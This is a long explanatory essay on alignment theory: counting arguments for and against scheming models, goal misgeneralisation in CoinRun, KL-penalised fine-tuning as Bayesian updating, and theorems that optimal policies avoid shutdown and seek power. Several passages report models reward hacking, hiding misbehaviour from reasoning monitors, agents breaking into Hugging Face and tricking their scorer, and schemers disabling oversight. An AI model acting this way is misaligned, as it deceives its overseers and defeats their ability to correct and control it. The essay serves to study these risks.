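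In other cases, agents pursued a colour or a useful intermediate step instead of the intended goal. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

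Langosco and colleagues also wrote down a posterior over goals. If R is a possible reward function and τ is the path an agent takes, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

One method infers goals from behaviour, so it needs observations from the new situation. It compares how probable a path would be if the policy were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the policy were a simple device reacting to its surroundings. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random. It can therefore distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and useful priors over goals are hard to define.

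### How many policies would fit?

In CoinRun, researchers can measure the prior by training agents and then moving the coin. Nobody can yet do this for AI systems much more capable than today's, so people have tried to work out the prior by argument. The best-known attempts are counting arguments. Their reasoning, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X.

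*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this reasoning to "schemers", models that do well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or other AIs. Much of the literature calls this behaviour deceptive alignment, a term Carlsmith avoids because people also use it for other kinds of deception. A schemer must understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current episode, and treat high reward as a way to achieve those goals. For example, it might behave well so that training doesn't alter its goals and its developers give it access to more resources.

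Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to scheme, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In the strict version of the argument, most of the possible models with high reward are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, training should select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation, if developers train it with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

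Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems, out of 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible answers each. Almost every function that gets the 992 right gives arbitrary answers to the rest, so on a simple count the network should get only about one in 20,000 new problems right, yet real networks do generalise to new problems.

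Networks can learn functions that do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network that got 98.5%, even though the bad networks were often close by in the space of possible weights. Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to give every possibility the same probability, because anyone can then get any answer by dividing up the possibilities differently. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%.

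### Counting programs instead of functions

Commenters on the essay answered that a count can predict good generalisation if it counts the right things. Suppose training picked a million random bits, ran them as a program, and kept the program if it fitted the data. If instructions for addition take 500 bits, the remaining bits can be anything, so a random string begins with these instructions with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A program that memorises the data has to store 992 answers of about 14 bits each, or some 14,000 bits, and its outputs on other inputs can be anything. The total probability of all such programs is roughly 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. So although addition is only one function, far more programs compute it than memorise the data.

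On this view, counting arguments and simplicity arguments are the same, because shorter instructions leave more bits free and so appear in more strings. Counting strings would also be the right way to find the prior for a version of Opt that breaks ties by choosing at random among the best-scoring strings. In the CoinRun example, if the instructions for "go right" were two bits shorter than those for "get the coin", "go right" would start with four times the probability.

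The same calculation can favour schemers or count against them, depending on how many bits it takes to specify the intended goal. Suppose a model can already plan, and a schemer needs 60 more bits of instructions for gaming its training. The schemer's final goal can be whatever the remaining bits specify. A model that pursues the intended goal needs no instructions for gaming, but its goal has to be specified. If this takes 100 bits, schemers are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as probable. If it takes 20, the intended model is more probable by the same factor. Carlsmith expects the intended goal to need few extra bits, since both kinds of model need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, and specifying a goal may only mean pointing to a concept the model already has.

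Nobody knows the real numbers, and neural networks aren't random strings of bits. Belrose and Pope think that what networks learn easily is evidence against scheming. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it could escape. One reply was that a powerful AI must be able to plan and deceive in any case, so we can't infer much about how it will use these abilities from how hard they are to learn.

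Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained model has a goal to count. The strict argument is easiest to picture if a model has a general planner and a separate slot into which training puts a goal. They think a trained network is more likely to have many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people summarise these habits as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would find odd ones that the classifier misjudges, such as cleaning the operating room forever, but wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrators.

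I find this convincing for a classifier that has learned which plans resemble past lawsuits. I find it less convincing for Christiano's benchmark, where an accurate M would also predict any reward gained through blackmail. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, though they don't state the same conditions as he does.

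### Would more varied training help?

In the discussion under the essay, one commenter pointed out that an enormous number of strange policies would get the coin in CoinRun's randomised levels and behave differently everywhere else. Yet a small share of randomised levels was enough to make the agents pursue coins, presumably because the strange policies are more complicated.

Moving the coin reduces the reward for "go right", but not for a competent schemer. If the schemer can tell that a level is part of training, it will get the coin wherever the developers put it. Its reward then matches that of "get the coin" on every training level, so adding more levels doesn't change the relative probability of the two. The agents in CoinRun were far too simple to scheme, so their improvement is good evidence about "go right" but very little about scheming.

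Scheming may reduce reward, however, and even a small loss can matter over a long training run. Suppose a schemer spends effort on planning and so misses one more coin in every 10,000 levels. Over 100,000 levels it misses ten more. If each miss divides its odds by e³, as in the earlier example, its odds fall by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Carlsmith thinks such losses probably outweigh any advantage schemers have in simplicity. He suggests developers could increase these losses, such as by putting models under more time pressure or making real chances to escape harder to tell from traps. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises schemer-like goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward.

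But he allows that the noise of training could hide the reward that scheming loses. A process that has already settled on a schemer might also never find the policies that score slightly better. Opt would have neither problem, because it would reject a schemer whenever another policy scored even slightly higher on U. It would reject an honest policy for the same reason, though, as the mislabelled questions in the diamond example showed.

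### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

So far, we have treated reward only as a way of selecting policies. Many people also assume that a capable policy will end up pursuing reward itself. Some alignment researchers reject this assumption for the common model-free methods. They think training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to a good result, and those computations needn't have anything to do with reward.

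If the heater controller with the robot arm has only ever earned points by heating cold rooms, training has strengthened its responses to cold rooms. It may later become able to work out that holding the wall thermometer at 20 degrees would earn more. But training has not strengthened plans to reach the thermometer, so the controller has no particular reason to carry them out. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms reach the best policy, but only if the algorithms try everything often enough, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

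Other researchers replied that selection should still favour reward-seekers. Once a system understands the world well, doing what it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than doing the task whenever the two differ, and in practice they will differ because human ratings and automatic tests never measure the task perfectly. Gradient descent would then gradually shift the policy towards seeking reward. A possible answer is that the system may already have the task as its goal by the time it understands how training works, and might then avoid experiences that would change that goal.

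Some of the disagreement is about how far the argument applies. One commenter would accept that agents won't necessarily pursue reward, but not the stronger claim that they won't pursue it. Another noted that an agent behaves much more like a reward maximiser if it uses reward to train an explicit predictor and then plans with that predictor. Several pointed out that earlier work on deceptive alignment had already distinguished what training selects for from what the trained model pursues. The argument also doesn't remove the worry about schemers, because a schemer needs some long-term goal, which need not be reward.

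The argument is no reason to worry less about Christiano's benchmark either. Opt considers every policy, including tampering policies that a real learner would never have tried, so the controller can tamper even if nothing in its code could be called a desire for reward.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

A more general way to think about the candidates is to ask what each pattern of thought does to its own chances of surviving training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a 2025 post by Mallen and Shlegeris, sets this out as a causal diagram. A pattern of thought inside the AI leads to actions, the actions have consequences, and one of the consequences is that the pattern still influences the AI once people are using it. Patterns that do more to bring this about are more likely to be found in the finished model. The post describes the main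 kinds:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at being selected because it will give them power to use for some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests.

In the ideal case, a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge behave identically in training, because each does whatever selection favours most, including cheating where that earns more reward. Their training behaviour therefore doesn't help to tell them apart, although they would act very differently later. Given access to a company's computers, a schemer might disable the oversight system. A fitness-seeker would be more likely to pursue a high score on its current task, but if it became capable enough, it could find creative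 and dangerous ways to get one. A kludge would probably keep flattering people and special-casing tests, and is unlikely to competently carry out kinds of plans it never needed before.

This makes reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, harder to interpret. An AI that special-cases a test has shown that it will cheat on this sort of test, but how dangerous it is depends on why it cheated. The theoretical model also leaves out much that could shape an AI's motives. According to the follow-up, these might come mainly from the AI's own reflection and deliberation, and once AIs have better memories and communicate more, culture among them may change their motives after training ends.

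### What larger models have done

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models to exploit coding tests and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. This counts against the idea that the models had learned only some tricks for coding tests, since there would then be no obvious reason for them to misbehave elsewhere. But a general tendency to misbehave could come from a long-term plan or from something much less organised.

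In the other experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised models when their written reasoning showed that they were misbehaving. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it, so their behaviour would have seemed to improve to anyone who looked only at the written reasoning. The penalty could only apply to misbehaviour that the reasoning revealed, so a policy could avoid it by hiding its cheating.

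In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had spent days trying to trick the program that scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Such a long effort suggests something more flexible than a fixed set of tricks, but it doesn't show whether the agents pursued the score as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

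Brennan and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why tests that reward only results can produce agents like this. The model starts with a population of copies of one agent. In each round, every copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards one of these two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action is replaced by m new copies, and the rest disappear.

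In a test environment that always rewards the task, a population in which a fraction f of copies choose the task grows by a factor of m × f per round. If one population has f = 0.9 and another has f = 0.6, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so if they start out equal, the first is about 58 times as large after ten rounds. A population that always chooses the task grows fastest, whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection depends only on their actions. Population shares change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes' rule, so two populations that act alike in the test keep the same relative size even if they would act differently elsewhere.

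Outside the test, a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In one numerical example, the environment rewards conduct in 61% of rounds, so such a population lasts 1.6 rounds on average. But real developers may not withdraw a model after its first violation, and that violation may do serious harm before they can.

The researchers also studied an agent that learns separately in each kind of situation. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

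(α + k) / (α + β + n),

where α and β describe its disposition before it has any experience. With α = 1 and β = 4, it starts at 20%. After ten encounters that all reward the task, it reaches 11/15, or 73%. In a situation it has never met, it is still at 20%, however much reward it has earned elsewhere.

Real networks carry experience over from one situation to another. One version of the model represents this by having the agent average over its initial disposition and the situations it has met. Its probability of choosing the task in a new situation then can't exceed the highest probability in that average. If some familiar situations almost always rewarded the task, this limit is close to 1 and gives little protection. Suppose an assistant has learned to send documents to colleagues who ask for them and to withhold them from strangers. When a contractor asks for a confidential file, the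 assistant's choice depends on whether it treats contractors more like colleagues or more like strangers. Its reward for the earlier requests is the same in both cases, so that reward can't show which it will do.

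## Does training work like a Bayesian update?

A posterior over policies predicts what training will produce only if training produces each policy with roughly its posterior probability. Researchers have made two claims that seem to support the view that it does, and people often treat them as the same claim.

Suppose developers train the same kind of network many times, each from a different random starting point. According to the first claim, each function turns up about as often as it would among randomly drawn networks that fit the same training data. According to the second claim, fine-tuning a single language model with a particular penalty changes the probability of each reply as Bayes' rule would if the reward were evidence.

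These are different kinds of probability. A developer might know that a chatbot either always or never answers a certain question with a joke, and be 36% sure that it always does. Or they might know that it answers with a joke 36% of the time. If they ask the question twenty times, they will get twenty jokes or none in the first case, and about seven in the second.

### A million trained networks

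Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the first claim on small classifiers in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that estimates the slope from a few training examples at a time. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stopped training as soon as the network got all 10,000 right, then recorded its answers on 100 other images and treated this list of answers as the function it had learned. They repeated the procedure a million times.

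They also needed to know how often random networks that got the same 10,000 images right would produce each list. Drawing such networks directly would take far too long, so they sampled a million lists from a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of how very wide random networks behave.

Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists, the same few dozen made up 90% of the results under both methods. The methods had 913 lists in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the common lists, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the random draws. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for images of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD.

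The researchers explain the match by volume. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the settings for a simple function can take up many orders of magnitude more space than those for a complicated one. SGD starts at a random point, so it is more likely to end up in a huge region than in a tiny one. This explanation should fail when no small group of functions has such a large advantage, and the match broke down when the researchers gave random labels to 20% of the training images. The lists that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. SGD's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the random draws.

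The details of training also mattered. With one variant of SGD, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior has no term for the number of images per step, so it can't predict this increase. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as secondary, and the effects are small compared with the difference between 2% error and the 50% that most possible lists would give.

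However, the 100 test images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that give the same answers on those images count as one function, even if they would differ on all other inputs. If the experiment were repeated in CoinRun with the coin on the right in all 100 test levels, "go right" and "get the coin" would count as the same function. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the odds between policies that differ only in unscored situations.

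*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), an older and even narrower result, analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits approximates a posterior. The result only covers the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it doesn't predict which optimum training will reach.

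### Drawing networks at random

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) reports a more direct experiment, which drew weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. These networks seemed to do about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. This supported the "volume hypothesis" that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If this is true, almost any method of finding weights that fit the data should produce a network that generalises, and the use of gradient descent explains little of why trained networks do.

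Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from unusually large weights. These weights made the network's outputs so extreme that, once it labelled the training images correctly, the loss was almost zero and training practically stopped. On a task with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights got 83.6% of new images right, compared with 82.8% for the random networks. From a standard starting point, SGD got 96.3%. Making the network wider improved SGD further but made little difference to the random networks.

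The training sets were tiny because random drawing quickly takes too much compute as the set grows. Random guessing would get 16 two-way labels all right once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this with a method from statistical physics. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, each of which is either 1 or −1, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. The program estimates how many of them reach each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy:

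1. Flip a few weights at random and measure the two accuracies of the new network.
2. Always accept the change if the new combination has a lower estimated count than the old one. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new one.
3. Raise the estimate for wherever the program now is, which makes it less likely to return.

After enough steps, the program visits all combinations about equally often, and the estimates are then roughly proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

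With 30 training images, a typical random network that fitted them got 28.5% of new MNIST digits right, while a network trained with SGD got 55.9%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images for all three types of network and for both digits and clothing, though in some cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues think the shrinking gap explains why Peleg and Hein, who used very little data, found a large advantage for SGD when another group, using much more data, had not. A gap of 7 to 12 points remained at 600 images. Similar accuracy is also weaker evidence than the match in Mingard's experiment, because two networks can get the same number of images right and make different mistakes.

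These networks are unusual in having only two possible values per weight, but there is a proof for ordinary weights too. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network W units wide and D layers deep whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, w wide and d deep, explains the data, then with high probability the random network's error rate is at most about

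wdWD / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose a network 10 wide and 3 deep would be enough, and the developers use one 1,000 wide and 10 deep. The numerator is then 300,000, although the larger network has about 9 million weights. As with random strings of bits, a simple solution leaves much of the large network free to vary. The result extends to data with some wrong labels, but gives no useful limit for a wide network when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

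Nobody could run this learner, and the proof doesn't establish whether SGD behaves like it. For matrix factorisation, a simple testbed for neural network theory, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, and that good generalisation then requires gradient descent. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports counterexamples to the related idea that solutions with more volume around them generalise better.

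### Language models and reinforcement learning

There is much less evidence about language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that randomly initialising a language model with 31 million parameters would produce the trained model, or one that behaves almost identically. Testing the first claim would also require measuring how often training produces that model, compared with others that fit the data equally well.

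In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) started from models that had already learned to predict text. They made thousands of copies of each model with small random changes to the weights, kept the 50 that did best on a set of training problems, and combined those copies' answers to new problems by vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, with the same amount of training computation. Random changes were more likely to improve larger models.

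The researchers concluded that specialists in many tasks lie close to a large model's weights. In October 2026, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* reported similar gains without changing any weights. Each copy of the model instead added its own fixed random numbers to the scores of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). This makes the gains from changing weights poor evidence for nearby specialists, though it doesn't rule them out.

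Gan and Isola compared random changes with reinforcement learning by accuracy, but two methods can reach the same accuracy and still produce different policies. The other experiments all used training data that was fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the data depends on what the policy does. For example, a robot that never tries the left door gets no evidence about what is behind it. One training run may therefore get evidence that another never gets, so a match on fixed data doesn't guarantee a match in reinforcement learning.

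### How a penalty turns reward into an update

The second claim is a mathematical result about an objective that developers often use to fine-tune language models. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after fine-tuning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the objective

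J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible replies to x. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π₀, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π moves away. The number β sets how much reward it costs to move.

To find the best π, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

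where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

If we put this into the objective in place of r, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*, so

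π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

Suppose the original model answers a question with a certain joke 1% of the time. The joke gets a reward of 1, every other reply gets 0, and β is 0.25. The joke's weight is 0.01 × e⁴, or 0.546, and the other replies have a total weight of 0.99. The joke's new probability is 0.546/1.536, or about 36%. With β = 1 it would be 2.7%, and with β = 0.1 it would be 99.6%.

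Filtering the original model's replies would give the same distribution. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are jokes, and we keep all of them plus a random 1.8% (e⁻⁴) of the other 9,900, or about 181. Jokes again make up about 36% of what remains. The ideal update therefore only changes how often the model gives replies it could already give, and a reply with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

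Without the penalty, the expected reward in this example is the probability of the joke, so the best policy tells it every time. With the penalty at β = 0.25, always telling the joke scores 1 − 0.25 × log(100), or −0.15. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.01, and telling the joke 36% of the time scores 0.11. If a second joke earned 0.99, plain reward maximisation would put all the probability on the first. The penalised objective would raise the first joke's probability relative to the second by only 4%.

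Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model explores well, because the model that maximises the reward gives only the highest-scoring reply. In practice, models trained this way become less fluent and more repetitive.

A real network may not reach π*, either because no setting of its weights produces that distribution or because training stops too early. The Bayesian view separates this problem from that of choosing the wrong target, and Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage. They also admit their account is preliminary. For example, it doesn't explain why, in experiments, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

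### When reward really is evidence

Developers choose the reward and β, so exp(r/β) needn't be the probability of anything. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) studies the case where the update is literally a posterior. This requires a single fixed probabilistic model in which some variable carries information, and the change in behaviour has to come entirely from that information.

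For example, suppose an audience applauds the joke 54.6% of the time and other replies 1% of the time. Someone outside the room who hears applause should conclude that there is a 36% chance that the reply was the joke. The fine-tuned model's probability of giving each reply equals the probability that the original model gave that reply, given that there was applause. If there is no audience, and the developers picked β = 0.25 because it worked well, the arithmetic is the same but the reward isn't evidence of anything.

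Ortega shows that, even in the literal case, the update reveals only relative rewards. The model would change in the same way if the joke earned 101 and everything else earned 100. An observer who knows β and sees both models can work out that the joke earned one point more than the alternatives, but can't tell whether replies to this prompt earned more than replies to another. Ortega also finds that, with several pieces of evidence, if the same estimate of future value has to be used whichever piece comes first, the reward descriptions for the different orders must be consistent with each other.

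### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to the original model, which imitates people, and still do things that people would never do. A common safety argument for the penalty assumes that staying close prevents this.

Suppose a careful person would never tell the joke. A model that imitates them has some uncertainty about this, so it gives the joke a probability of 1%, and fine-tuning raises this to 36%. The KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 for the person and about 1 for the fine-tuned model. But the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the person is infinite, because the model sometimes tells a joke that the person never would. With ordinary distances, two things that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other, but this isn't true of KL divergence.

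Their main theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs a higher prior. The theorem concerns an event that has never happened in the imitator's data. Every program the imitator considers has a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues high reward. If the variant takes Δ more bits to write, its prior is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. As with the two CoinRun policies, data from before the event can't change this ratio. So after the event, at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability belongs to programs that pursue reward, and a policy that acts like them has a divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

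Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. With Δ = 100 bits, the divergence is at most about 69 in the units used above, which gives a penalty of at most about 17 points of reward at β = 0.25. If an agent could gain more than that by taking over its own reward channel, doing so would still increase its reward after the penalty, even if the people it imitates would never do such a thing. More training data helps very little, because as simple events occur, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

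The theorem shows that such a policy exists. Opt would find that policy or one that scores higher, but real training might find neither. Real language models also only loosely resemble the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. However, they fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for moving away from Mixtral, an open language model, and found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody has a practical version to test.

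### What someone who knows the reward can infer

For a classifier like those in Mingard's experiments, we can reasonably predict what training will produce from how often random networks that fit the data compute each function. The probability that training produces a function can differ from that frequency by nearly a factor of ten, so the prediction works best when the candidates' frequencies are very far apart. Odds of a trillion to one, as in the calculation about schemers, could support a conclusion if someone could establish them, but the 4 to 1 in the CoinRun example is too small. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even large odds support a conclusion only if we also assume that the frequencies match training as closely as they do for these classifiers.

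If training reaches the optimum, the formula for π* allows a more exact inference. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.25, no reply can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as it was in the original model. A harmful reply that started with a probability of one in a billion therefore stays below one in 18 million, whatever average reward the model earns. This limit holds only for prompts on which training applied the objective. On other prompts, the model's behaviour depends on how changes to its shared weights affect its replies there, which the formula doesn't describe.

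The limit also weakens quickly as the possible reward grows. In a long task where the total can reach 10 points, the factor is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷, so even a very unlikely plan could become common. To rule the plan out, we then need to know how probable the original model makes it in that situation, not just that no human has ever carried it out.

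## Can an analysis assume that optimisation succeeds?

Christiano's second claim is that, with Opt, nobody has to worry about optimisation difficulty. A designer can predict what an objective will produce just by comparing scores. If an honest policy earns 100 points and no dishonest one earns more than 90, Opt returns an honest policy. Real training might stop at a dishonest policy with 90 points, and the designer would then have to work out whether the objective was wrong or the search had failed.

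It is easy to make the same assumption about real systems without noticing. A policy is optimised for reward if some process selected or adjusted it to earn more, and optimal if no other policy earns more. Chess programs are optimised for winning, but as far as anyone knows, none of them plays perfectly. Alignment researchers have often treated optimised policies as optimal, partly because an optimal policy is easier to reason about than the one training actually produces. In the 2010s, many also expected advanced AI to search explicitly for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the optimal policy is a better guide to how that kind of system would behave.

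In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano separated the question of whether a safety method would work with perfect optimisation from the question of whether real training can solve the optimisation problems the method needs solved. He didn't expect a practical version to succeed unless the idealised one did, and he preferred to study the idealised one first so that he could see what a method needs without thinking about algorithms. The practical version can be made easier to train. For example, if a safety method has to keep up with a neural network, developers could train the two together and let them share weights, so that the method doesn't have to rediscover everything the network has learned.

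This order of work makes sense when safety depends on training finding a good policy. Sometimes, though, the analysis implies that the best policy is harmful, and real training may then prevent the harm by failing to find that policy.

### Most rewards favour staying alive

The best-known results of this kind concern power. Nick Bostrom and others had argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to try to keep running and gain resources, because both make almost any goal easier to achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, for optimal policies.

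In a simple example from the video game Pac-Man, the player dies at once if he goes left, but can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. A reward function can assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these three endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. If survival led to 999 possible endings instead of two, and all the rewards were different, death would be best in only one assignment in 1,000.

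The theorem extends this count to more complicated worlds. Suppose relabelling some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its values among the states make the larger set optimal as make the smaller set optimal. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, which is a very small set of outcomes. Policies that maximise average reward over the long run therefore tend to avoid it.

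Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the value of the optimal policy starting from state s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

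The proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledged that counting every rearrangement equally doesn't account for the fact that developers choose rewards deliberately.

Thorstad (2026) argued this last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent maximises its own values, not rearranged versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour another state. The number of such rearrangements is worrying only if training could easily have produced one of them instead.

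His other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds the second answer plausible, but it also undermines the original argument from counting states, because the number of states is then a poor guide to what the agent will prefer. He adds that wanting to keep one's options open is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, just as wanting money is very different from robbing a bank.

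*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis more credit but finds limits on what it predicts. In many situations, no general notion of power ranks an agent's options, so knowing that the agent tends to seek power doesn't help predict which option it will choose. The thesis is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

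### From optimal policies to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the policy be optimal. It called a way of making decisions "retargetable" if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes (A) to another (B). Suppose every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these settings share any of those rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

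Procedures can be retargetable even if they fall well short of perfect optimisation. For example, a learner might try five actions at random and then keep using whichever earned the most reward. After 50 random tries, the chance that it has missed any of the five is less than one in 10,000, so it nearly always settles on the best one and responds to a rearranged reward as an optimal policy would. A program that takes the same action regardless of the reward is not retargetable at all.

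Between these extremes, retargetability depends on how well the learner explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items from rooms full of traps. DQN, an influential 2015 reinforcement learning method, explored too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of rewards for the items would have changed that, so DQN wasn't retargetable in this respect. A method that could explore the next three rooms would be retargetable. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards makes it go to the sword instead.

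They speculated that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. On this view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, even though resisting might have earned them more reward.

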